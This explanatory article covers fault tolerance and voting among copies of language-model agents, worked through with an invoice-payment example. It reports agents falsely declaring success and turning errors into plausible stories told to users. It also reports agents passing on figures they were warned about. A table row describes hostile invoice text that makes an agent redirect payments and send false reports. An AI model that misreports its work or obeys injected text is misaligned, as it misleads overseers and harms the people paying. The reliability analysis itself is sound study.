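# Redundancy and fault tolerance in distributed systems, applied to groups of language model agents

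## Faults, failures and the kinds of redundancy

Fault tolerance is the ability of a computer system to keep working acceptably when some of its parts fail. Engineers achieve it through redundancy, which means giving the system more than it needs when nothing fails, such as a spare machine, a repeated calculation or an extra digit that reveals a copying mistake. The practice is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Antonín Svoboda's SAPO, a Czechoslovak machine of 1951, used voting to detect memory errors, and aircraft, space probes and payment networks have since relied on similar methods.

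A distributed system is a group of computers or separate programs that cooperate only by sending each other messages. They share no memory, and a message can take any length of time to arrive. If one part fails, the rest can keep working, which makes distributed systems attractive for fault tolerance. But across a network, a crashed computer looks the same as a slow one, a problem that a single machine does not have.

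A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calls tools such as databases, file systems and web services, and keeps its own working context, the running text of what it has read and done so far. A group of agents that each have their own context and communicate by messages closely resembles a distributed system. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) test this comparison in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*.

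A fictitious company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month. Its agents, which run on separate machines, compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record and pay the ones that match.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

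Suppose the program that turns a company's scanned invoices into text has a bug that drops minus signs. The bug is a fault, and it stays dormant until a supplier sends an invoice with a credit on it. When an agent opens the converted file, its context then contains an error, a charge of 500 euros where the supplier granted a credit of 500. The error has no effect outside the system if the agent recomputes the total from another document before it pays. If the agent pays based on the wrong figure, that is a failure, and the company is 1,000 euros worse off. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error causes a failure depends on the redundancy in the system and on whether the system ever uses the part of its state that is wrong.

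The chain repeats at every level. When one part fails, its wrong output becomes a fault in the next part and can cause a new error there. The converter's failure is a fault in the agent's input, and the agent's wrong payment is a fault in the company's books. The same event can therefore be a failure of a single agent and only a fault in the group around it. Fault tolerance tries to stop the chain at that point, so that one agent's failure does not make the group fail.

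Designers sort faults by what the rest of the system sees:

- In a crash fault, a part stops and sends nothing more.
- In an omission fault, a part skips a reply, or the network loses a message, and work otherwise continues.
- In a timing fault, the right reply comes at the wrong time, usually too late.
- In a wrong-value fault, the reply comes on time and its content is false.
- In a Byzantine fault, a part may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients.

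The last class takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city try to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat, so that two loyal generals act on different information. Avižienis and colleagues reserve the word "Byzantine" for this kind of inconsistency, but it now usually refers to arbitrary behaviour in general.

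A component that goes silent is easier to handle than one that sends false content, because the others only have to notice the silence, whereas they need some way to tell false content from true. Engineers therefore try to turn severe faults into milder ones. A network attaches a check code to every message and discards any message whose code does not match, which turns a wrong value into an omission. Two processors can run the same instructions side by side and halt at the first disagreement, which turns a wrong value into a crash. Both methods need an exact comparison that takes little computation, and such a comparison is hard to make with agents.

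Every fault-tolerant design depends on an assumption about which faults will occur. Avižienis and colleagues write that fault tolerance is severely limited when this assumption is wrong, either because parts fail in a way nobody planned for or because parts that the designers thought were independent fail together.

### Safety and liveness

The requirements on a system usually combine safety, which means that nothing wrong ever happens, and liveness, which means that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it contains an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued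 into a run that satisfies it. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement that can be expressed as a property in this sense can be split into these two parts.

*Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) illustrates safety and liveness with traffic lights at a crossing. Safety requires that no two lights show green at once, and liveness requires that a waiting car eventually gets a green light. For the invoices, safety means that the company never pays money it does not owe and never pays the same invoice twice. Liveness means that it eventually pays every invoice that matches. The company needs both, since an agent could satisfy safety by paying nothing, or liveness by paying every invoice on arrival.

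Gärtner classifies fault tolerance by whether safety, liveness or both survive the fault. If both survive, the system has masked the fault. If only safety survives, the system is fail-safe: it may stop, but it does no harm. The ground control system of the Ariane 5 rocket masked a single component failure but stopped in a safe state after two in a row, because its designers considered protecting the cargo and the launch site more important than launching. If only liveness survives, the system keeps going but delivers some wrong results, which Gärtner calls nonmasking tolerance. A company that pays invoices would presumably choose a fail-safe system too, since a late payment is easier to fix than a wrong one.

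### Redundancy in space, in time and in information

Redundancy in space means having extra parts. Replicas, for example, are copies that do the same work, so if one fails another still has the answer. Redundancy in time means doing the work again, as when a program resends a lost message or reruns a calculation. Redundancy in information means storing or sending more data than the content requires. In the simplest case, the parity bit, the sender adds one bit to make the number of ones in the message even, so if a single bit flips, the receiver finds an odd count and detects the error. Gärtner lists only two kinds of redundancy and counts the parity bit as redundancy in space. A log is also redundancy in information, since a part that records its steps lets its replacement see how much of the work was done. The company's paperwork already has this kind of redundancy because the quantity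 appears on the order, the delivery record and the invoice.

A system needs some redundancy to tolerate faults. Gärtner shows that a program that uses every state and every action in normal running has none left for detecting or repairing a fault. Redundancy alone is not sufficient, however, and the kind has to suit the fault. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which recur whenever the same conditions do, from elusive faults, whose triggers are so complex that they rarely recur. A retry often gets past an elusive fault, but with a solid design fault a retry or an identical copy fails in the same way, and only a copy with a separate design helps.

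A system with redundancy can respond to a fault in three ways. Masking hides the fault so that the output stays correct, usually by a vote among replicas. Recovery detects the error and then returns the system to an earlier good state or moves it forward to a new one. Reduced service keeps only part of the job going, for instance by working more slowly or handling only urgent requests. Avižienis and colleagues point out that masking also conceals the gradual loss of spare parts, so a system can use up its redundancy unnoticed until the last good copy fails. Practical designs therefore detect and repair faults while masking them.

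### Machine faults and agent faults

Each class of machine fault has a counterpart among agents:

| Fault class | In a machine | In an agent that handles invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A server loses power | The agent's process dies after invoice 412 |
| Omission | The network drops a message | A note that an invoice is a duplicate never reaches the agent that pays |
| Timing | An overloaded server replies too late | The run stalls while it waits for the bank's web service |
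| Wrong value | A memory chip returns a false number | The agent approves the wrong amount and reports a match |
| Byzantine | A broken sensor sends different readings to different computers | Hostile text inside an invoice makes the agent redirect payments and send its partners false reports |

Agents crash and stall in almost the same ways as conventional distributed systems, because they run on ordinary software. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the gateways that connect applications to several model providers, includes a familiar kind of stall. A gateway used a lock to limit the rate of requests, but one error path never released it, so requests stayed blocked permanently.

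Omission failures among language model agents can occur without a network fault. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists cases in which an agent ignored a relevant tool result or never shared it with the agents that needed it. Resending messages, the classical remedy, does not help if no agent wrote the message.

The confident wrong answer is the characteristic fault of agents, and researchers disagree on how to classify it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as crash faults because they are incorrect but not adversarial, and so claims the smaller number of replicas that crash protocols need. This label does not fit, because a crash protocol assumes that a faulty component sends nothing and that any message received is true, whereas a wrong agent sends an answer that looks right. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) calls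 every unreliable agent Byzantine, but distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the protocol but answer wrongly, from adversarial agents, which act arbitrarily and may send different messages to different neighbours. The reliable agents cannot tell which kind they are dealing with. This scheme is better because it recognises false content as the problem and still separates accidents from attacks.

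*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) gives a finer list, with seven classes of fault for replicated agents. Some are familiar from distributed systems, such as a crash or a replica working from an out-of-date copy of the shared record. Others are new, such as a premise with no support in the shared record, or an unvalidated claim that spreads from one replica to the next. In the older terminology, these two are a wrong value and its propagation.

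Comparing replicas to detect faults works less well for language model agents than for machines. Machine replicas are deterministic, so any difference between the outputs of two replicas given the same program and input is evidence of a fault. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* lists divergence under identical contexts as a separate class of fault. Two agents that are working properly may also report the same correct decision in different sentences, so a comparator that halted at every mismatch would often halt when there was no fault. Requiring a fixed answer format, such as "pay" or "hold" plus an amount, removes much of this problem for invoices but little of it for essays.

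*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees against Byzantine faults do not apply to agents, because those guarantees assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour and a fixed number of faulty members. The first reason is overstated. Lamport and colleagues require only that the loyal generals follow the algorithm, which ordinary code can do on an agent's behalf. Each general may form his own opinion, and the traitors may do anything. The second reason is stronger, because the guarantee holds only up to a certain number of traitors, and hostile text that spreads from agent to agent can push a group past that number.

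Natural language is another source of faults. A machine rejects a message in the wrong format, but an agent told to "settle the March invoice" may pay it or close a dispute about it, and its reply will be fluent either way.

The most important gap for fault tolerance is that agents often fail without warning. Avižienis and colleagues call these failures unsignalled, as opposed to signalled failures, where a mechanism detects the loss and warns the user. The experiments in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) trace fabricated answers to the agent's first contact with bad data, when it accepts a damaged tool result without detecting the problem, before any retry begins. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how often agents declare success when they have failed. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where the final database state shows whether the agent did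 the job, such false success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly announce completion.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes the same thing in daily use. Wu documented 22 incidents in eight weeks in one personal-assistant system that had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. At least 28 times, an error signal failed to reach a human in a form they could act on. In the worst class of incident, the model turned the error into a plausible story and told it to the user. One system is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism has no equivalent in a disk or a network card.

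Some agent failures are visible immediately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers deliberately damaged the messages between agents. Of the resulting failures, 21% gave no immediate signal and the rest showed at once. However, damaged messages may be easier to spot than an agent's own misreading.

An agent may use a faulty result even after being warned about it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied tools that return wrong data with no error message. In 64.4% of the runs where an added consistency check warned the agent that a result looked wrong, the agent reported the suspect figure anyway. Its stated confidence dropped, and many of its reports mentioned the warning. The outcome depended far less on the model when the harness, the ordinary code that runs the agent's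 tool calls, decided what to do with a failed result. In the invoice example, this suggests that the software controlling access to the bank account should hold a doubtful payment, whatever the agent recommends.

### A thousand invoices

The numbers for the fictitious company are also made up. One agent, attempting each invoice once, gets 2% of them wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, every error is a payment that should not go out: the agent pays the wrong amount, pays a duplicate, or pays for goods that never came. A single agent handling the month's 1,000 invoices therefore makes about 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 wrong payments.

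Of those 20, about 15 (1.5% of invoices) are slips that a second attempt at the same invoice would probably avoid. The other 5 (0.5%) come from documents that mislead every copy of the agent, such as a second bill for goods already paid for, with a new number and date. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the 15 behave like elusive faults and the 5 like solid ones.

The number of slips varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.015 × 0.985), or about 3.8, if they occur independently across invoices. The 5 misleading documents cause 5 wrong payments on every attempt, so most attempts end with between 12 and 28 wrong payments in total. The agent flags none of these payments, and its final report lists them all as matches.

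## Voting over repeated attempts

The most direct use of redundancy is to do the same work several times and compare the results. The arithmetic is simplest when errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one copy does not make another copy more likely to get the same item wrong. Of the company's 20 wrong payments, the 15 slips fit this assumption and the 5 caused by misleading documents do not. Most voting schemes still treat every error as a slip, and they work very well when that assumption holds.

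### Two copies and three copies

Suppose two agents check the same invoice, and one approves 500 euros while the other approves 50. At least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Two copies can therefore detect a fault but cannot correct it. Navigators who used clocks to work out their longitude had the same problem, and an old rule was to go to sea with one chronometer or three, never two. With three copies, two that agree outvote the third. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy. More generally, a system needs 2f + 1 copies to mask f wrong answers, because it takes f + 1 right answers to outvote them.

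Let e be the probability that one copy gets an item wrong. Suppose that copies err independently and, as the worst case, that wrong copies always agree with each other. A vote among three then goes wrong when exactly two copies err, with probability 3e²(1 − e), or when all three err, with probability e³, for a total of 3e² − 2e³. If all of the company's errors were independent, e = 0.02 would give 0.00118, or about 1.2 wrong payments a month instead of 20. With five copies, at least three must err, which has probability 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵, and wrong payments would fall to about 0.08 a month, roughly one a year.

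The gain from voting shrinks quickly as each copy's error rate e rises. Voting over three copies cuts errors by a factor of 17 at e = 0.02, but only by about half at e = 0.2. Above e = 0.5, the vote is wrong more often than a single copy.

Two copies can be the better choice where stopping is safe. If the company pays only when two agents agree and sends every other invoice to a clerk, both agents are wrong on about 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 invoices, a third of the errors that three copies let through. However, the clerk has to check the roughly 39 invoices on which the agents disagree. Stopping on disagreement makes the design fail-safe, whereas a vote among three masks the fault.

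### When the voter fails

The formula 3e² − 2e³ ignores errors in counting the votes. Suppose the company's voting program has a bug that lets through a wrong payment on one invoice in 1,000. That adds one wrong payment a month however many copies vote, so the total is about 2.2 a month with three copies and 1.1 with five. The voter is a single point of failure, a part that can make the whole system fail by itself. Engineers usually accept one voter because it is much simpler than the copies, though a few designs, including the computer that guided the Saturn rockets, triplicated the voters as well.

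In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, John von Neumann worked out how to handle circuits in which every part is unreliable, including the voters. Each part fails with a small probability ε, independently of the others. His design feeds the outputs of three copies of a circuit into a majority part, which passes on whatever value at least two of them share. If each copy's output is wrong with probability η, the voted output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), where 3η² − 2η³ is the error probability with a perfect voter. The voted output's error probability never falls below ε, because the final voter itself fails with that probability.

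Voting is still useful in such a machine because it stops errors from accumulating. When von Neumann repeated the vote after every stage, the error settled at a fixed level if ε was below 1/6 (about 10% for ε = 8%). Above 1/6, it drifted towards one half, where the output carries no information. His proof for arbitrary circuits required ε below 0.73%, and each additional layer roughly tripled the number of parts. A calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

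His second construction avoids relying on a single final part. It replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same signal, and repeats every operation N times in parallel. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage combines wires in small groups, which pushes a bundle near 0% or 100% even closer to that value. A large enough bundle makes the error as small as desired. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 20,000 in fewer than one in 10¹⁸. The technique was impractical in 1952. Von Neumann estimated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors.

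The restoring stage works only if the wires in a group fail independently. Wires that branch off from the same part carry the same error, so von Neumann shuffled the bundle between stages. He also conceded that it was unrealistic to assume that each part's probability of failure stays constant regardless of its inputs and history. Copies of one language model have the same problem because they share everything the model has learned.

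### Juries and pluralities

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the general rule for majority votes between two options as a theorem about juries. Suppose an odd number of jurors vote independently and each is right with probability p. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with every pair of jurors added and approaches 100%. If p is below one half, accuracy falls towards zero.

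Adding two jurors changes the verdict only when the others are split by a single vote. The new pair corrects a wrong verdict if both are right and overturns a right verdict if both are wrong. Overall, the first outcome is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second, where p is each juror's chance of being right, so the extra pair helps exactly when p exceeds one half. At p = 0.6, three jurors are right 65% of the time and 101 jurors about 98%. At p = 0.4, 101 jurors are right only about 2% of the time.

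With more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even when most voters are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. Out of 100 attempts, about 30 will agree on the right answer and about 10 on each wrong one, so the answer with the most votes, the plurality, is almost certainly right. This works only if the right answer is more likely than any other single answer. If the model is right 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over many attempts will almost always pick that wrong answer, which makes voting less accurate than a single attempt.

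The phrasing of the question therefore matters. If agents can answer only "pay" or "hold", all the wrong ones give the same answer, so the vote can't benefit from wrong answers being split. Asking for an exact amount in euros allows wrong answers to differ, and a program can still compare the amounts.

### Self-consistency

Voting became popular with language model users through self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model answers the same question many times, writing out its reasoning each time, and a program returns the most frequent final answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Voting works best when mistakes are frequent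 but varied, as they were in models of that time.

The gains have since shrunk. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) repeated the method with newer models, which solve many of the old test problems in one attempt, and found that accuracy levels off early and in some configurations declines with many samples. Accuracy can improve steadily with every added sample only on questions where the most likely answer is right, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists such improvement as a property of the method. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models on hard science problems, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the problems. The study also looked for a signal that takes little compute and shows in advance which problems to vote on, but neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its next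 words worked.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) helps to explain the change. The study compared the same model with and without written reasoning, over five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. With reasoning, the model was wrong less often, but its wrong answers were more alike, which made voting less effective. The study also tested seven schemes that gave more weight to confident answers, and none improved significantly on a plain count in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

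Voting therefore suits some questions much better than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) separate slips in reasoning, which vary from sample to sample, from gaps in knowledge, which make every sample fail in the same way. Their paper synthesizes other people's experiments, and they say they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), voting works well when a program can reliably match the answers, but otherwise extra votes can produce "a confident shared error".

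### One vote for every step

Even a low error rate is serious in a long task, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. An agent that errs on 1% of steps gets about 100 steps into a task on average before it fails. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, therefore voted on every step, much as von Neumann's circuits restored the signal after every operation. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks it takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Language models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go had succeeded with up to five or six disks, beyond which their success rate dropped to zero.

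MAKER has each agent choose a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the agent returns the next move and the position after it. A program passes both to the next agent. No agent sees the rest of the history, so old text cannot distract it.

For each move, the program keeps asking fresh agents until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes, a rule Meyerson and colleagues call first-to-ahead-by-k. In the worst case, all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Let p be the probability that each vote is right. Swapping right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. The odds that the step comes out right are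 therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. At a 1% error rate, each vote of margin multiplies the odds by 99, and a margin of four gives about 96 million to 1.

A task of s steps succeeds only if every step does, which has probability (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ. Solving this for k gives the smallest margin that reaches a target probability t for the whole task:

k = ⌈ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p) ⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up. For 20 disks, s is 1,048,575. With a target of 95%, t^(−1/s) − 1 is about 4.9 × 10⁻⁸, and its logarithm is −16.83. At a step error of 1%, the denominator is ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 and the quotient is 3.66, so k = 4. At a step error of 0.1%, the denominator is −6.91 and the quotient is 2.44, so k = 3. Rounding down would cut the chance of success to about one in three in both cases.

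Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, so a million steps at a 1% error rate need some 4.3 million calls to the model. The required margin k grows with the logarithm of s, so the total number of calls grows as s ln s, only slightly faster than the task. A task a thousand times as long would need k = 6 instead of 4. If each agent made 1,000 moves instead of one, at the same error rate, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and by the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

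The same rule would suit the company's invoices, again assuming that errors are independent. With e = 0.02 and k = 3, the agents need about 3.1 attempts per invoice, and the expected number of wrong payments is below 0.01 a month. A fixed panel of five uses more attempts and lets through about nine times as many wrong payments. First-to-ahead-by-k does better because it takes extra votes only on the invoices that agents disagree about, and the first three votes agree on 94% of them.

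### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on a random sample of steps, which was possible because the right move at every step is known. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, because the formula predicted that it would finish the task far more cheaply than the larger proprietary models they compared. In two independent runs of the model over the same 10,000 steps, no step had an error in both runs. They estimated that they needed k = 3.

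They also discarded suspicious outputs. If an agent wrote more than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or returned its answer in the wrong format, the program ignored its vote and asked another agent. Outputs longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long outputs were so rare that they hardly affected the average error rate, but errors clustered on particular steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when the program accepted long outputs and repaired badly formatted ones, and less often when it discarded them.

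MAKER then solved the 20-disk puzzle, all 1,048,575 steps, without an error. Most steps were decided after three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that. One step took 18 rounds. In the sample responses for that step, the wrong answers move disk 13 onto a much smaller disk because the model misread which end of a list was the top of the stack. Two groups of agents made this illegal move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so the program counted their votes separately. The right answer still won, but a step like this shows that some steps are harder for agents than others.

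This result comes from one run on a puzzle that a few lines of ordinary code can solve, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan without making mistakes, and it suits that purpose well. The result depends on three conditions. The steps must be known in advance, and the researchers supplied both the steps and the strategy. The answers must be exactly comparable, so that a program can count votes. At each step, the model must be likely to give the right answer, and no wrong answer can be more likely. A company could meet the first two conditions for invoices by fixing the checks and the answer format. It cannot guarantee the third condition, and it usually has no list of right answers to test this against.

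In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show a case where the third condition fails. They applied the same one-step division and a first-to-ahead-by-3 vote, without the rule for discarding outputs, to Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, two rows of n coloured pieces have to change places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it in 76% of runs at n = 11 (143 moves) but in only 16% at n = 12 (168 moves). Both puzzles are thousands of times shorter than the one MAKER solved.

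Voting collapsed because from n = 12 on, o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Most steps had almost no errors, so the average error rate does not explain the collapse. On the bad steps, o4-mini tended to drop one piece when copying a long row of identical pieces. On such a step (1 − p)/p is greater than 1, so a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. One such step ruins the run, because the next agent starts from the wrong position and cannot detect the error.

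Pushkin and Abbé got further by changing the question when the agents disagreed on a step. Their system asked for predictions eight moves ahead, some from the current position and some from the one before, and counted each prediction as a vote for the step it implied. A model that failed on a step when it started there often got it right when it started one move earlier. This method raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 12 from 16% to 56% and reached 76% at n = 13, using more than four times as many tokens. The results show that repeated attempts need to differ in more than random word choice.

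### Wrong answers are not crashes

*The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the company Lyzr, claims high reliability for business tasks such as matching invoices. Its system divides the work into small steps and has five agents attempt each one, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the agents disagree too much, the system adds more, up to thirteen. The paper is named after a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million, and it reports reaching exactly that rate with agents that each err 5% of the time.

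The figure of 3.4 defects per million is calculated, not counted from mistakes in finished work. An appendix takes the defect rates from the binomial formula for independent errors, but for thirteen agents that formula gives only about 1 defect per million. The calculation also fails under the system's stopping rule, which accepts any answer with at least 60% of the votes. Three matching wrong answers out of five therefore settle a step before any extra agent runs. If errors are independent and wrong agents agree, as the formula assumes, this happens on about 1,160 steps per million. The paper's bound for correlated errors allows about 4,000 defects per million at a correlation of 0.08, its own estimate for different model families.

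The voter is another weak point. The system compares free-text answers by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping answers whose numbers are similar. A language model then picks the best answer from the largest group. This method recognises "$5M" and "$5,000,000" as the same amount, but it could presumably also group two amounts that differ by one digit. The reliability formula in *The Six Sigma Agent* has no term for the grouping or the model that makes the final choice. By von Neumann's argument, the system can be no more reliable than that final choice.

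The paper counts model errors as crash faults, so it uses only 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f errors. The system does need that many, but because f + 1 right answers must outvote f wrong ones. If agents could only crash, f + 1 would be enough to get an answer without voting. Crash protocols use 2f + 1 members so that any two majorities share at least one member that has a record of the group's earlier decisions. Here, 2f + 1 agents are enough because a single trusted judge collects all the votes, and groups without such a judge need more.

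Describing agent failures as crashes also obscures the most important assumption behind voting, that wrong agents rarely agree with each other. If three of five agents crash, the remaining two still give the company the right amount, but if three make the same mistake, the company pays the wrong amount and the record shows a majority in favour of it.

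## Why copies fail on the same question

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before anyone used voting to combine the answers of language models. When three computers run the same program and vote on the result, two can outvote one with a broken chip, but a bug in the program affects all three.

In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams independently write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the results as the versions run. The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), list systems that already used pairs of separately written programs, including the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg, which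 turned red if the two programs disagreed. Nobody had yet run an experiment designed to test whether such programs fail independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a small anti-missile program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out mistakes that the programs had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked 241 results per input against a reference program that had been through several million tests.

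The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and versions from both universities shared failures. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of these programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of them among the 231. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

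Three versions voting together still failed roughly 18 times less often than a single version, on about 0.004% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have cut the failure rate more than 600-fold.

Avižienis and several of his former students objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. They blamed a "casual programming process", student programmers, too few acceptance tests and a problem too small to allow much variety, and said their own experiments at UCLA had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the latest UCLA study counted identical faults but did not report how often versions failed together, and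 that faults that look unrelated can cause failures on the same input. The results of a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 tests, in which one of the critics took part, also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. In that experiment, a single version failed on 0.6% of inputs and three voting versions failed on 0.02%.

The critics may have been right that stricter methods produce fewer shared mistakes, but they offered no test of that claim. For the most demanding uses, a test may be impossible. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software needs. American rules for airliners in effect allow critical systems one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

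The other obstacle to N-version programming was cost, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again because language models have made programs so cheap to write. These experiments again raise the question of whether the versions fail independently.

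### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Many of the programs that failed together had different bugs in unrelated parts of the code. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two teams that never meet will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

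E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the figure for independent failures. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Perfectly isolating the teams therefore does not make their programs fail independently, because even teams that are equally likely to make a mistake tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

The same reasoning applies to repeated samples from one language model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the error correlation between such samples, ρ, which runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for samples that are always right or wrong together. If the model gets question k right with probability pₖ, and p̄ is the average over all questions, then

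ρ = Var(pₖ) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

The samples never communicate, so the whole correlation comes from differences in difficulty between questions.

Five of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices mislead every copy. On each of the other 995, each copy independently has a probability of about 0.015 of making an error. Two copies are therefore both wrong on 5 + 995 × 0.015² ≈ 5.2 invoices a month, compared with 0.4 if all errors were independent. The correlation is (0.0052 − 0.0004)/(0.02 × 0.98), or about 0.25. A vote among three copies leaves 5 + 0.7 = 5.7 wrong payments a month, compared with the 1.2 given by the formula for independent errors. Five copies leave 5.03, and adding more copies cannot reduce the total below 5.

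### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. Let each of N voters be wrong with probability e, and let every pair have correlation ρ. A single vote, counted as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, has variance σ² = e(1 − e), and each pair of votes has covariance ρσ². The number of wrong votes then has variance

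Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so correlation inflates the variance by the factor 1 + (N − 1)ρ. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of wrong votes, σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. A panel of M independent voters would have a variance of σ²/M. The two are equal when

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This M is the effective number of votes. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.464 among 15 models from nine families of providers, on a mix of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. At that correlation, the 15 models count for two independent votes, and a thousand such models would count for 2.2. The correlation between models of different families was barely lower, at 0.459. *The Six Sigma Agent* estimated it at 0.08. On harder questions, Chen measured 0.38 across families,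 still almost five times that estimate.

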